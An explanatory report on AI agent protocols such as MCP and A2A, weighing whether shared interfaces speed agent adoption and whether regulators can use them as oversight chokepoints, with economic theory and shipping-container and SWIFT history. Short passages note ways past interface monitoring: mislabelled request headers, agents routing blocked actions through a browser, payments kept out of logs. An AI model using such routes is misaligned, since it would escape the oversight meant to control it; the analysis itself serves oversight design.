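# Interface standards for AI agents: their effect on the speed of adoption and their use for oversight

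## How agents connect to tools, and the two claims about standards

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools. The model alone produces only text. Asked to send a parcel, it can list the steps, but a person has to carry them out and report what happened. A post from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the main agent protocols, describes the result as extra coordination and checking that uses up the time the model was supposed to save.

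Tools close that gap. A tool is a piece of outside software, such as a calendar or a booking system, that an agent can operate. A tool call is a structured request from the agent for that software to read data or carry out an action.

Most business software accepts requests from other programs through an application programming interface (API), a published set of commands, each with a fixed form. Every company designs its own API. One parcel carrier may expect a postcode in a field named "zip" and another in a field named "postal_code", so a developer who wants an agent to use both carriers has to write code for each. A protocol removes part of that work. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) defines a protocol as a standardised set of rules for the format and exchange of data between systems. It adds that the line between a protocol and a standard is blurred in practice,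 because protocols often become standards through adoption. A specification that becomes a standard this way, without the approval of a formal standards body, is a de facto standard. More broadly, an interface standard is any shared specification that lets separately built systems work together without custom connections.

The most widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in November 2024. Its spread raises the questions of whether a common interface makes people and companies adopt agents faster, and whether regulators can use it to monitor and restrain what agents do. Both answers depend on what passes through the interface.

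### One request, message by message

Suppose an employee of a lamp shop asks an assistant on her computer to send a four-kilogram parcel from Leeds to Hamburg by Friday. The application she types into is the host. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture documentation, the host controls permissions, enforces consent requirements and assembles the material the language model reads. The host runs one or more clients, small components that each communicate with exactly one server. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to agents through MCP. Here the carrier runs a server with two tools, one for quotes and one for bookings.

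The client first requests the server's list of tools. The reply contains each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. It also includes a limit on how long the client may keep the list before fetching it again.

The host then sends the employee's request and the tool descriptions to the language model, which returns the name of a tool and the arguments for it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not govern this step. According to the project's overview, the protocol covers only the exchange of context, and each application decides how to use its model.

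The employee may get a chance to stop a tool call before it leaves the host. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them automatically, and adds that a human SHOULD always be able to deny a call. In technical specifications, SHOULD marks a strong recommendation rather than a requirement, which is marked by MUST, so a host that lets every call through without asking can still comply.

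If the call goes ahead, the client sends the server a message of roughly this form:

```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: book_delivery

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "book_delivery",
            "arguments": {"from": "Leeds", "to": "Hamburg",
                          "weight_kg": 4,
                          "deliver_by": "2026-12-11"}}}
```

The part in braces follows JSON-RPC, a common format for one program to ask another to run a named function. A real request also carries the protocol version, the client software's name and version, and a list of the features it supports. The two lines at the top are headers, which repeat the type of request and the name of the tool outside the body of the message. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) made these headers compulsory for remote connections, so that a gateway between client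 and server can route, meter or refuse a call without opening the body. The release candidate for that version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains that servers must reject a message whose headers and body disagree. Otherwise, a client could label a booking as a request for a quote and get it past the gateway.

Before acting, the server can return a result that marks the call as incomplete and contains a question, here whether to book at £24.60. The host shows the question to the employee, and the client sends the original call again with her answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this mechanism to have users confirm the price of a new project before creating it, or confirm a query that would delete data.

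Once the employee agrees, the server translates the call into a request to the carrier's API, probably containing the two addresses, the weight, an account number and a credential. MCP does not specify how the server does this, so its author decides. The carrier's system replies with a booking number and a collection time. The server puts these in a result with the same identifier as the original call, and the client passes the result to the host. The host adds it to the material the model reads, and the model either writes a confirmation for the employee or produces another tool call. If she asks on Thursday where the parcel is, the model passes the booking number to a tracking tool.

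The host keeps the full conversation. By design, a server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into other servers, so the carrier learns the weight and the addresses but not why the shop is sending a lamp to Hamburg. This protects privacy but makes it harder to judge an agent's conduct from its tool calls. A server can also run as a local process on the employee's own machine, so the messages need not cross a network where a gateway could read them.

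### Tools on one side, other agents on the other

The carrier might offer its own agent instead of a booking tool. The shop's agent would then hand over a task, "get this to Hamburg by Friday", and let the carrier's agent choose the route and vehicle. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, covers this case. Under A2A, an agent publishes an agent card, which lists its abilities and the address where others can contact it. An agent that needs help consults these cards and delegates the task without a person arranging the handover. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP as concerning how an agent calls a capability and A2A as concerning how one agent gets another to do work.

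An MCP call names a specific operation and its arguments. An A2A task may run for hours, and the agent that accepts it can send progress updates without disclosing its plans, its prompts or the tools it uses. Xiong and colleagues think this opacity appeals to companies that want to cooperate without exposing their internal workings, but they warn that it makes verification harder and liability harder to assign. If the carrier's agent books the wrong lorry, the A2A messages may show only that it accepted a task and later reported a failure.

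Large consumer products already use A2A. Huawei uses it to connect Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, with agents inside individual apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Tencent is integrating WeChat with such assistants so that users can start messages or video calls through them.

What each protocol covers may still change. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent messaging and agent identity among the priorities for MCP's coming versions.

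### From one company's release to shared protocols

MCP began in the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed the idea to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic published it as open source on 25 November 2024, with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems. At that point Anthropic was the only company promoting the specification, and competitors had good reason to launch their own.

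On 26 March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced support for MCP, first in the company's toolkit for building agents and later in ChatGPT's desktop application. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) called the decision notable partly because Anthropic, which had created MCP, was OpenAI's best-funded startup rival. A new version of MCP with a stronger authorisation mechanism came out the same week.

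In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Cursor had adopted MCP by then.

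A2A took a similar path. Google donated it to the Linux Foundation, and in August 2025 IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it. The first stable version came out in March 2026 and included cryptographically signed agent cards. On 17 August 2026 A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. In Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the foundation's executive director, Mazin Gilbert, said there is "a big difference between an open protocol and open standard". Both protocols remain de facto standards. The foundation is an industry consortium, and Bucknall and colleagues distinguish such consortia from formal standards bodies like the International Organization for Standardization.

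The current MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026. Its main change was to make the protocol stateless, so each request now contains everything a server needs to handle it. In earlier versions, the client and server first opened a session, and later requests referred back to it. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) has since announced two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. Additions since July have come as separate test versions. The timeline in *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) includes the most recent, a November 2026 beta of a feature named Events.

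### The trigger claim

The trigger claim is that a common interface standard causes people and companies to start adopting agents much faster. The obvious precedent is the shipping container, a box of agreed dimensions that ships, trains and lorries can all carry.

Several parties have come close to saying this of agent protocols. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* said that custom connections made connected AI systems "difficult to scale". The Agentic AI Foundation, writing about A2A, said that the cost of multi-agent systems lies in the integrations between agents, not in the agents themselves. In a statement for the July 2026 release, Tina Schuchman, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, credited MCP with letting her company's agent platform grow from dozens of integrations to thousands. All of them build or look after the protocols they praise. Each says that a standard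 makes connections easier, but none says outright that the difficulty of connecting systems had been holding back adoption.

A testable version of the claim is that once a standard reaches a group of users, their use of agents grows markedly faster than before, and faster than it would have grown with custom connections. The second comparison is hard to test because language models became much more capable over the same two years in which MCP spread. Rapid growth in agent use after November 2024 is therefore weak evidence that the standard sped up adoption.

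Comparing users who got access to the standard at different times would give better evidence. The video editor DaVinci Resolve Studio and the animation program Cinema 4D both gained built-in MCP servers in September 2026. If agents' share of the work in those programs jumped that autumn but stayed flat in similar programs without a server, that would be good evidence for the trigger claim. It would also be good evidence if the same model did the same tasks more cheaply or more reliably through a standard interface than through custom code.

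The very high counts of MCP servers and downloads are weaker evidence, because they measure the spread of the protocol rather than the use of agents. A figure from Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, measures use more directly. In the same set of statements, its director of AI strategy reported that agents make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month. He attributed this to the adoption of MCP, but one company's share at one date cannot show what the share would have been without MCP.

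The claim would be weaker if adoption did not speed up when the standard arrived, or if it sped up whenever a better model appeared. It would also be weaker if the obstacle to adoption were something a message format cannot fix. Vincent Caldeira describes one possible obstacle in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*. Models that call company software often invent field names, leave out required values or confuse the arguments of one operation with those of another. Caldeira recommends stricter schemas, which can catch some of these errors. But a company will hesitate to deploy agents that fill in the booking form wrongly, however easily they can reach it.

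### The chokepoint claim

The chokepoint claim is that enough agent activity passes through the standard interface for regulators to observe and constrain it there. Bucknall and colleagues come near to both claims when they write that protocols make it easier for agents to act reliably in the world and also offer an opportunity for "attribution, oversight, and certification". Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue for shifting from controlling access to data towards controlling actions as they happen, and title one section "The Enforcement Point Moves to the Tool Call". Vendors make the commercial version of the argument. Schuchman, for instance, valued MCP partly because a single connection point centralises governance, identity and observability.

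That version of the claim is narrower than it sounds. A company that routes its own agents through an enforcement proxy, a program that checks, blocks or logs requests between agents and tools, chose to do so and can dismiss an employee who bypasses it. A regulator has to deal with companies that would rather avoid oversight. Bucknall and colleagues observe that the protocols succeeded through soft power and network effects (a standard becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it), without a mandate, and that implementers remain free to deviate from them.

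The claim therefore depends first on how much of what agents do goes through the standard interfaces. It would be supported if measurements showed that most of agents' consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to strangers, are sent as MCP or A2A messages. It would be weakened if agents were found to do much of the same work by typing commands, operating a web browser or calling APIs directly, or if an agent blocked at the interface got the job done another way.

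Coverage is not enough if the messages contain too little information. The booking request above includes the name of the client software, which the client fills in itself, but not the employee's instruction. An investigator would want to know who ordered the action and on whose authority. If investigators could reconstruct real incidents from interface records alone, that would be strong evidence for the claim about oversight, and repeated failure would be strong evidence against it. Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, are sceptical. They call MCP a necessary layer for interoperability but not "a complete governance solution", because a description of what a tool does cannot guarantee that a given call is authorised or safe in context. They think the controls belong largely in the host, where the architecture already places consent.

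Neither claim implies the other. MCP's first design principle is that servers should be extremely easy to build, which would help a standard trigger adoption. But it also lets thousands of individuals offer tools to agents, and many of them have no compliance department or fixed address where a regulator could reach them. Conversely, models may become good enough at writing their own connections that a standard adds little speed, while banks and hospitals still insist on one because they want every call in a single log.

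The two claims can also conflict. Each check that a regulator attaches to the interface makes it slower or more expensive to use, and an agent that can reach the carrier's website through a browser can bypass the interface.

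## What economic theory predicts

A common interface saves developers work. Suppose a market has N agents and M tools, and every agent needs every tool. Without a standard, developers have to write a separate connection for each pairing, or N×M connections in all. With a standard, each agent's maker writes one client and each tool's owner writes one server, or N+M programs in all. For ten agents and 200 tools, that means 210 clients and servers instead of 2,000 custom connections.

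A standard saves less work when agents have few tools in common. If each of the ten agents uses twenty tools that no other agent uses, developers need 200 custom connections without a standard. With a standard, they need 210 components, one for each agent and one for each tool. If all ten agents use the same twenty tools, the standard reduces the count from 200 to 30. The number of agents also limits the saving, because one server replaces at most one custom connection per agent. A standard can therefore cut the count by at most a factor of ten when there are ten agents, and it saves nothing when there is only one.

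Newcomers gain the most from a standard. The maker of an eleventh agent can write one client instead of the 200 custom connections it would otherwise need to match its rivals. The lamp shop from the earlier example, with one assistant and a handful of tools, gains only if the carrier has already written a server. The shop then has almost no connection work left, because other companies have done it.

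The count also doesn't measure how much work each connection takes. Avoiding the 1,790 connections in the first example saves 3,580 working days if each takes two days to build, but about 300 hours across the whole market if a language model can write each custom connection in ten minutes.

### From cheaper connections to faster adoption

Connecting tools is only part of deploying an agent. A company also has to choose the task, test the agent, train staff and decide who answers for its mistakes. Let f be the share of deployment effort that goes into connections, and suppose the standard divides that part by k. Total effort falls from 1 to

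(1 − f) + f/k

and the speed-up is 1 divided by this sum. Engineers call the same relation Amdahl's law when they estimate how much one faster component will speed up a whole computer program.

If connections take 30% of the effort and the standard makes them ten times easier, total effort falls to 73% of its original level, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. If connections take 80%, total effort falls to 28%, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative, and only measurements of real deployments can establish f, the share of effort that connections take.

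| Share of effort spent on connections (f) | Speed-up if connections are 2 times easier | 10 times easier | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

When f is small, a better standard hardly speeds up deployment. If connections take 30% of the effort, eliminating that work entirely would speed up deployment by a factor of only 1.4. A successful standard also limits how much later ones can help. When f is 0.8 and k is 10, connections make up only 29% of the remaining effort, so later improvements to the interface could speed up deployment by at most another factor of 1.4.

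The formula can overstate the effect on adoption because companies do some of this work in parallel. If a legal review takes three months and programmers finish the connections in the first month, making the connections easier to build does not bring the launch forward.

A modest saving in work can cause a jump in adoption when many companies are close to breaking even. Suppose a hundred companies each think an agent is worth 80 hours of work, but deploying one takes 100 hours. None of them deploys one. If an interface standard cuts the work to 73 hours, all of them do. A standard could trigger adoption through this saving alone only if connections take up most of the deployment work or a large group of companies is close to breaking even.

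### Network effects and tipping

Network effects can be direct or indirect. Telephones have direct network effects because each new subscriber is one more person to call. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, illustrated the indirect kind with personal computers. Buyers care how many other people own a similar machine because programmers write more software for popular ones. Agent protocols mostly have indirect effects too. A shop that uses MCP benefits indirectly from its other users, because they give shipping carriers a reason to write MCP servers that the shop can use.

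In a survey of network effects and policy, Gandal models a user's benefit from a network as a stand-alone benefit plus y^b, where y is the number of users and b is above 0 and at most 1. If b were 0.5, a protocol with 10,000 users would offer a network benefit of 100, and a rival with 2,500 users would offer 50. The rival would have to be better by 50 units in some other respect to match the larger protocol.

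In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers choose a product based on how large they expect each network to become. The same costs and tastes can therefore lead to several outcomes, some with a single firm and others with many. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and so it comes to dominate. OpenAI's support for MCP in March 2025 may have sped up adoption partly by persuading developers that no rival standard would catch up.

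Economists say a market tips when it swings towards one product like this. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* defines tipping as the increase in a firm's dominance caused by indirect network effects. It measures tipping by comparing a market's expected concentration with the concentration that would arise without those effects. Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance*, a plain account of the same study, describes how a small early lead grows as users attract more software, which attracts more users.

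Tipping, in which a market converges on one standard, helps explain which protocol wins, but it gives little support to the claim that a common standard triggers faster adoption. MCP could take the whole market for connections while agent use grows no faster than it would have with three rival protocols.

Katz and Shapiro's model does give the claim some support elsewhere. With two equally successful suppliers, total sales z satisfy one of these equations:

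- Products that do not work together: z = ⅔ × (A + v(z/2))
- Products that work together: z = ⅔ × (A + v(z))

In the model, buyers value a product more when its network is larger. If two products split the market equally and do not work together, each buyer benefits from only half the market. If they do work together, each buyer benefits from all of it, so total sales are higher. A shared standard should therefore raise the number of adopters. But the model has only one period, so it cannot show how quickly they adopt.

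The model also predicts that firms with large networks or strong reputations will tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks will tend to favour it. Anthropic, whose assistant had far fewer users than ChatGPT, fits this prediction. OpenAI fits only if the network that mattered was the stock of MCP servers, where OpenAI started behind.

### Waiting too long and settling too early

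Network effects can also delay the adoption of a better technology. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 how an industry can stay with an old standard even though every firm would prefer to switch, which they called excess inertia. Firms switch if they know that all of them want the new standard, but if they are unsure of one another's preferences, each may wait for the others.

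In a hypothetical example, a company earns 5 if it keeps its old interface, 8 if it moves to a new one and its partner follows, and 2 if it moves alone. It expects to gain from moving only if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to follow. If two such companies each put that chance at 40%, both will keep their old interfaces, although both would earn more by moving together.

This is probably the best theoretical case for the trigger claim. If companies have been holding back because they do not know which interface will win, a clear winner could lead many of them to adopt at once. The size of the effect depends on how much a company loses by guessing wrong. A company can add an MCP server while keeping its existing API, so it loses little if the protocol fails. If the payoff from moving alone is 4 in the example instead of 2, the company needs only a 25% chance that its partner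 will follow. This kind of inertia should then have been weak already, so a standard would have less of it to remove.

Premature lock-in occurs when users settle on a standard before anyone has found its faults and then cannot agree to leave it. Farrell and Saloner showed in 1986 that early adopters of a new technology can start a wider shift to it without considering the losses of those still using the old one. For agents, premature lock-in might speed up adoption at first and slow it later, as companies reach the limits of an interface designed for simpler uses.

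How often this happens is in dispute. Heikkilä, Ali-Vehmas and Rissanen (2022), in *The Link Between Standardization and Economic Growth*, think economists cite the harms of standards more readily than the benefits, as in the story that typists are stuck with an inferior keyboard, QWERTY. They point to evidence that standards organisations are good at selecting important technologies. That evidence is of limited use for MCP, which one company designed and released without going through a standards organisation. *Does Quality Win?*, a study of high-technology markets, is more relevant because it concerns competition between products. It reports that network effects strengthen the advantage of better products.

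MCP's own history also suggests that companies can settle on a protocol without being stuck with its first design. The July 2026 version removed sessions, a basic feature of earlier versions. Such changes are possible while most developers follow the same maintainers, but each one requires work from people who run clients and servers. Lock-in helps regulators by making the interface harder to abandon, but it hinders them if the messages lack information that an investigator needs, because adding it later means persuading thousands of developers to change.

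Economic theory offers less on how standards affect whole economies than on how they affect single markets. Heikkilä and colleagues found no article in the five leading economics journals from 1996 to 2018 on the link between standardisation and growth. Anyone who predicts that a standard will speed up automation across an economy is therefore extrapolating from models of single markets.

### Gateways between old and new systems

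A company rarely has to discard its old systems to use a new standard. Economists use the term "gateway technology" for a device or convention that lets separate systems work as one. In *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, David and Bunn (1991) studied one such device, the rotary converter, and its influence on the spread of alternating current and the displacement of direct current between 1890 and 1910. American electricity companies were then divided between the two. The converter turned alternating current into direct current, so companies could generate and transmit alternating current while still supplying customers whose motors needed direct current.

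An MCP server does a similar job when it translates an agent's call into a request to a carrier's old booking system. The carrier does not have to replace that system, so it can offer a tool much sooner. This favours the trigger claim, but it also lets the carrier keep old procedures that an agent cannot speed up.

In *The Standardized Container*, Egyedi distinguishes dedicated gateways, which link particular systems, from generic gateways, which follow a standard and can link any number of systems. A custom connection between one assistant and one carrier is a dedicated gateway. MCP is a generic gateway, like the shipping container that Egyedi studies. Replacing dedicated gateways with a generic one reduces the number of connections from N×M to N+M.

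Egyedi also argues that a gateway in transport has to reconcile political and operational differences as well as technical ones. Countries have different road rules, and railways and shipping lines have different safety needs. For agents, this suggests that a shared message format is not enough. It lets the shop's assistant reach the carrier's booking system, but it does not settle who pays for a wrong booking or whether the carrier's terms allow an agent to accept them. In the speed-up formula, settling these questions belongs to the part of deployment that the standard does not speed up.

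### The delay after the dynamo

Electric power also shows how long companies can take to reorganise around a technology after they can connect to it. David's *Computer and Dynamo* compares the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator, to explain why rapid innovation had brought such slow gains in measured productivity. His *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) restates the argument with dates.

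Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power capacity of American manufacturing. Electricity's share rose from about 5% in 1899 to 11% in 1904, but did not pass 50% until the 1920s. Devine (1983) puts the share at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

Factory owners first used electricity without changing the factory's layout or how materials moved through it. Under group drive, an electric motor turned the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, and these drove a group of machines. Under unit drive, each machine had its own motor, so owners could redesign the factory and save on buildings and equipment. David found that the shift to unit drive was strongly associated with the surge in manufacturing productivity between 1919 and 1929.

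David dates the main technical components of a universal electricity supply system, including rotary converters, to around 1903. The connection problem was largely solved by then, but American factories took roughly another two decades to get half their mechanical power from electricity.

In the lamp shop, group drive would correspond to an assistant that books parcels while an employee still checks each booking and copies the number into a ledger. Unit drive would correspond to reorganising orders, stock and accounts so that a sale leads to a delivery without anyone retyping anything. A standard makes the first arrangement easy, but the second requires the owner to change how people work, and David's argument implies that most of the gain comes from that change. If he is right, the number of connections to tools will grow quickly, while the amount of work that companies hand to agents will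 grow more slowly.

The economist Jack Triplett objected that computer prices had fallen far faster than electricity prices, so the dynamo's history was a poor guide to the speed of computerisation. David disputed the price comparison and added that the pace depends on how easily firms can change the many other parts of production that a new technology affects. Agents may have an advantage because a company can change software permissions faster than it can rebuild a factory, though contracts and job descriptions may take longer to change.

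David warned against using the dynamo's history to predict how long other technologies will take. He thought the close numerical match between the two cases was more likely a coincidence than a sign of identical causes, and wrote that nothing about the path of a new technology is predetermined. His history shows that a long delay is possible even after the technical connections exist, but not that agents will need forty years.

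### Observing a hub and closing it

The chokepoint claim concerns power over a network, a subject that political scientists have studied more than economists. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where others already have. A state with authority over a hub can gain the power to observe what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and to deny others access to it (the chokepoint effect). The chokepoint claim covers both effects, so its meaning of "chokepoint" is broader than Farrell and Newman's.

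Their main example is SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, which carries payment instructions between banks. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that a competitor, now Citibank, was developing. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

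SWIFT's size did not immediately give governments access to its records. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, asked for them. SWIFT refused, arguing that it resembled a telephone operator and that officials should ask the banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. The Treasury then used the data to trace terrorist finance.

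Denying access to SWIFT took a separate decision. In March 2012, under American pressure, the European Union prohibited financial messaging services from serving sanctioned Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Farrell and Newman doubt that either side could easily have cut the banks off alone. SWIFT was based in Belgium, so Europe had jurisdiction, but the EU's fragmented institutions made it unlikely to act without American pressure.

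"Weaponized Interdependence" concludes from its case studies that, to exploit a network's hub, a state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and institutions able to use that authority. The internet shows that a state may be able to collect information through a hub without being able to cut others off from the network. American agencies gathered enormous amounts of data from companies and cables within the country, but the government lacked the institutions to make technology companies cut others off, and it also saw advantages in an open network.

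The chokepoint claim is weaker for MCP than for SWIFT. SWIFT is an organisation that handles every message, whereas MCP is a specification, and its messages travel directly between a client and a server without passing through the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol. If the lamp shop books a parcel, the foundation has no record of it that a regulator could demand.

Hubs may still form around an open protocol, as they did around the internet's protocols. Farrell and Newman note that about 300 cables carry 97% of internet traffic between continents, although the internet's early admirers thought no one could control it. For agents, the hubs might be the companies that run the most popular assistants, the cloud services that host MCP servers, or the enforcement proxies that large employers install. A regulator would then need authority over those companies, and the protocol would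 mainly make their records easier to compare.

Law can help create a hub as well as exploit one. In 1997 the European Commission ruled that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to follow an open access model, which brought in more banks. Heath (2025), in *Constructing a global panopticon*, argues that four legal processes (herding, enclosure, legibility and jurisdictional politics) created the conditions for using SWIFT as a weapon at several critical points. On this view, the share of agent activity that regulators can observe depends partly on laws that they and others have yet to write.

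### How much a regulator could see

That share is the product of three fractions:

coverage = share of actions that pass through the interface × share of those that someone records × share of those records that reveal what the regulator needs

If 60% of agents' actions pass through the interface, someone records 70% of those, and half of the records show who authorised the action, the regulator can see what it needs for 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21%, of actions. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show how a regulator can lack the information it needs about most actions even when each share is at least half.

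Coverage cannot exceed the smallest fraction, which is also the one most worth improving. In this example, recording every call would raise coverage from 21% to 30%, while making every existing record informative would raise it to 42%. Requiring companies to keep logs may therefore achieve less than changing what the logs contain.

The product counts every action equally, although a regulator cares more about a large payment than a request for a weather forecast. An agent might make 990 harmless queries through MCP and ten payments through a web browser. Coverage could then be very high overall but zero for payments. Regulators would need to calculate the figure separately for each kind of action that worries them.

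Coverage can also fall once someone starts using it for oversight. After Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT, President Vladimir Putin spoke of countries setting up alternative payment systems, and Farrell and Newman expect other states to look for ways around hubs that could be used against them. If a logging rule led companies to move a third of their interface traffic elsewhere, the first fraction in the example would drop from 0.6 to 0.4 and coverage would drop to 14%. The companies that moved would probably include those with the most to hide.

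Coverage also does not measure whether investigators can obtain the records. In 1992 SWIFT had records containing what investigators wanted, but it refused to provide them, and the investigators had no way to get them. Nor does coverage measure the ability to prevent harm. A log that arrives the next morning can help explain a fraudulent payment, but stopping the payment requires a control that can recognise and refuse it before it goes through.

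Low coverage may still be enough to catch repeated misconduct. If each unauthorised action had an independent 21% chance of appearing in a useful record, a company that took twenty such actions would have a 99% chance of leaving at least one trace. The chances are unlikely to be independent, however, because a company could send all its unauthorised payments through a browser and leave no trace at the interface.

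## What container standards did to shipping and trade

The shipping container is the main precedent for the trigger claim. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* treats it as a prime example of the benefits of international standards, according to Opportimes' *The History of International Containers* (2026). Containers transformed the docks, but economists disagree about how much trade they created and when. Their estimates also measure the effect of using containers, not the effect of agreeing on their dimensions.

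### From the Ideal-X to an international standard

Before containers, dockworkers loaded general cargo piece by piece, a method called breakbulk. *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time* (Levinson, 2017) reports that a typical ocean-going ship of the 1950s carried about 200,000 separate crates, bags, barrels and bales. Moving goods across an ocean often cost 15% or even 20% of their value.

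On 26 April 1956, a crane in Newark, New Jersey, lifted 58 aluminium truck bodies onto an ageing tanker, the Ideal-X. Five days later the ship reached Houston, where trucks were waiting to collect them. Federal rules barred truckers from owning ships, so the ship's owner, Malcom McLean, had sold his large trucking company to buy a shipping line. He named the new business Sea-Land.

Other companies followed with boxes that suited their own routes. Levinson writes in an essay for the Australian National Maritime Museum that McLean's first containers were 33 feet long, while Matson, which sailed between California and Hawaii, used 24-foot containers, and an Australian ship carried containers 16 feet 8 inches long. Some owners saw an advantage in being incompatible. The New York Central Railroad used its own design so that customers could not send their freight by the competing Pennsylvania Railroad.

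The US Navy wanted all containers to be the same size, because it might have to use a mixed fleet of commercial ships to supply troops in a war. At its urging, American transport companies began discussing a standard in 1958 in MH-5, a committee of the American Standards Association. Egyedi, who drew on former participants and a Swedish archive, shows how much existing transport law determined the result. Road rules set the width at 8 feet. Railways could carry boxcars of up to 40 feet. Sea-Land's 35-foot container matched the longest trailer that every state allowed, but several states raised their limit to 40 feet in 1959, and the committee dropped the 35-foot option. In 1961 it settled on boxes 8 feet wide, 8 feet high and 10, 20, 30 or 40 feet long.

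Sea-Land and Matson together carried 70% of US container traffic in 1965, and neither accepted the committee's standard sizes. In 1961 the Federal Maritime Board had announced that only ships designed for those sizes could receive construction subsidies (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, 2015). The two companies pressed the government to accept their own lengths as well, and Congress amended the Merchant Marine Act so that the standard sizes got no preference.

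The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set up a container committee, TC 104, in 1961. The committee decided to specify what a container had to withstand and leave the choice of material open, which ended a dispute between American supporters of aluminium and European supporters of steel. Width was harder to settle. In 1963 the Dutch delegation proposed 2,500 millimetres, which was 62 millimetres wider than the American 8-foot container, because most European roads allowed it. The United States, Britain and Japan would accept the wider box only if the maximum length fell to 30 feet. The Europeans gave up the extra width because they expected cargo volumes to grow and wanted the 40-foot box more.

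The committees also had to choose a corner fitting, the part of a container that cranes and locking devices attach to. Sea-Land owned the patent on the leading design. Its inventor, Keith Tantlinger, had left Sea-Land and now chaired the American group working on fittings. He asked Sea-Land to release the patent, and it did so by letter on 29 January 1963, even though the standard excluded Sea-Land's 35-foot box. TC 104 unanimously accepted a modified version of the design in 1965. ISO approved the fitting in June 1967 and published its dimensions in February 1968. In the American National Standards Institute's obituary of Tantlinger, a later chair of TC 104 said the ISO design could not have existed without the patent's release.

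### Whether the standard started the boom

The first container services between the United States and ports in Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany began in 1966, before ISO had finished its standards. *Unified Container Shipping Industry Data From 1966* (Matsuda and Otani, 2022) notes that Sea-Land started its service that year with 226 containers, each 35 feet long, a length ISO never adopted. Sea-Land, the largest container company in the world's largest market, could therefore enter international trade without using standard containers.

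Levinson nevertheless calls the variety of boxes the biggest barrier to the growth of container shipping. A factory that packed its goods into one line's container had to wait for space on that line's ships and could send them only to ports the line served. Rua (2014) adds in *Diffusion of Containerization* that before 1966 only the United States and Australia used containers, and only for domestic trade. She dates the international standard's approval to 1967 and finds that most of Western Europe adopted containers within five years of it.

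The order of events cannot show what effect the standards had, because investors could act on a standard before ISO published it. A port ordering a crane in 1966 already knew which fitting the committee had chosen. Other things also changed around that time. American companies had by then spent ten years improving cranes and ships. In 1967 Sea-Land won a contract to supply US troops in Vietnam. The contract paid for the round trip, so Sea-Land could sell the empty space on its returning ships, and from 1968 it filled that space with Japanese televisions and stereos.

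Most likely, Sea-Land and Matson proved that containers worked, and the standard then allowed companies to enter the business without owning a whole transport system. Bernhofen and colleagues describe how leasing firms expanded their fleets after standardisation, so shippers could rent containers instead of buying them. By 1990 the world's containers had a total capacity of about 5.1 million TEU (20-foot equivalent units). Egyedi reports that only 1.6% of them did not match ISO's standard heights and lengths.

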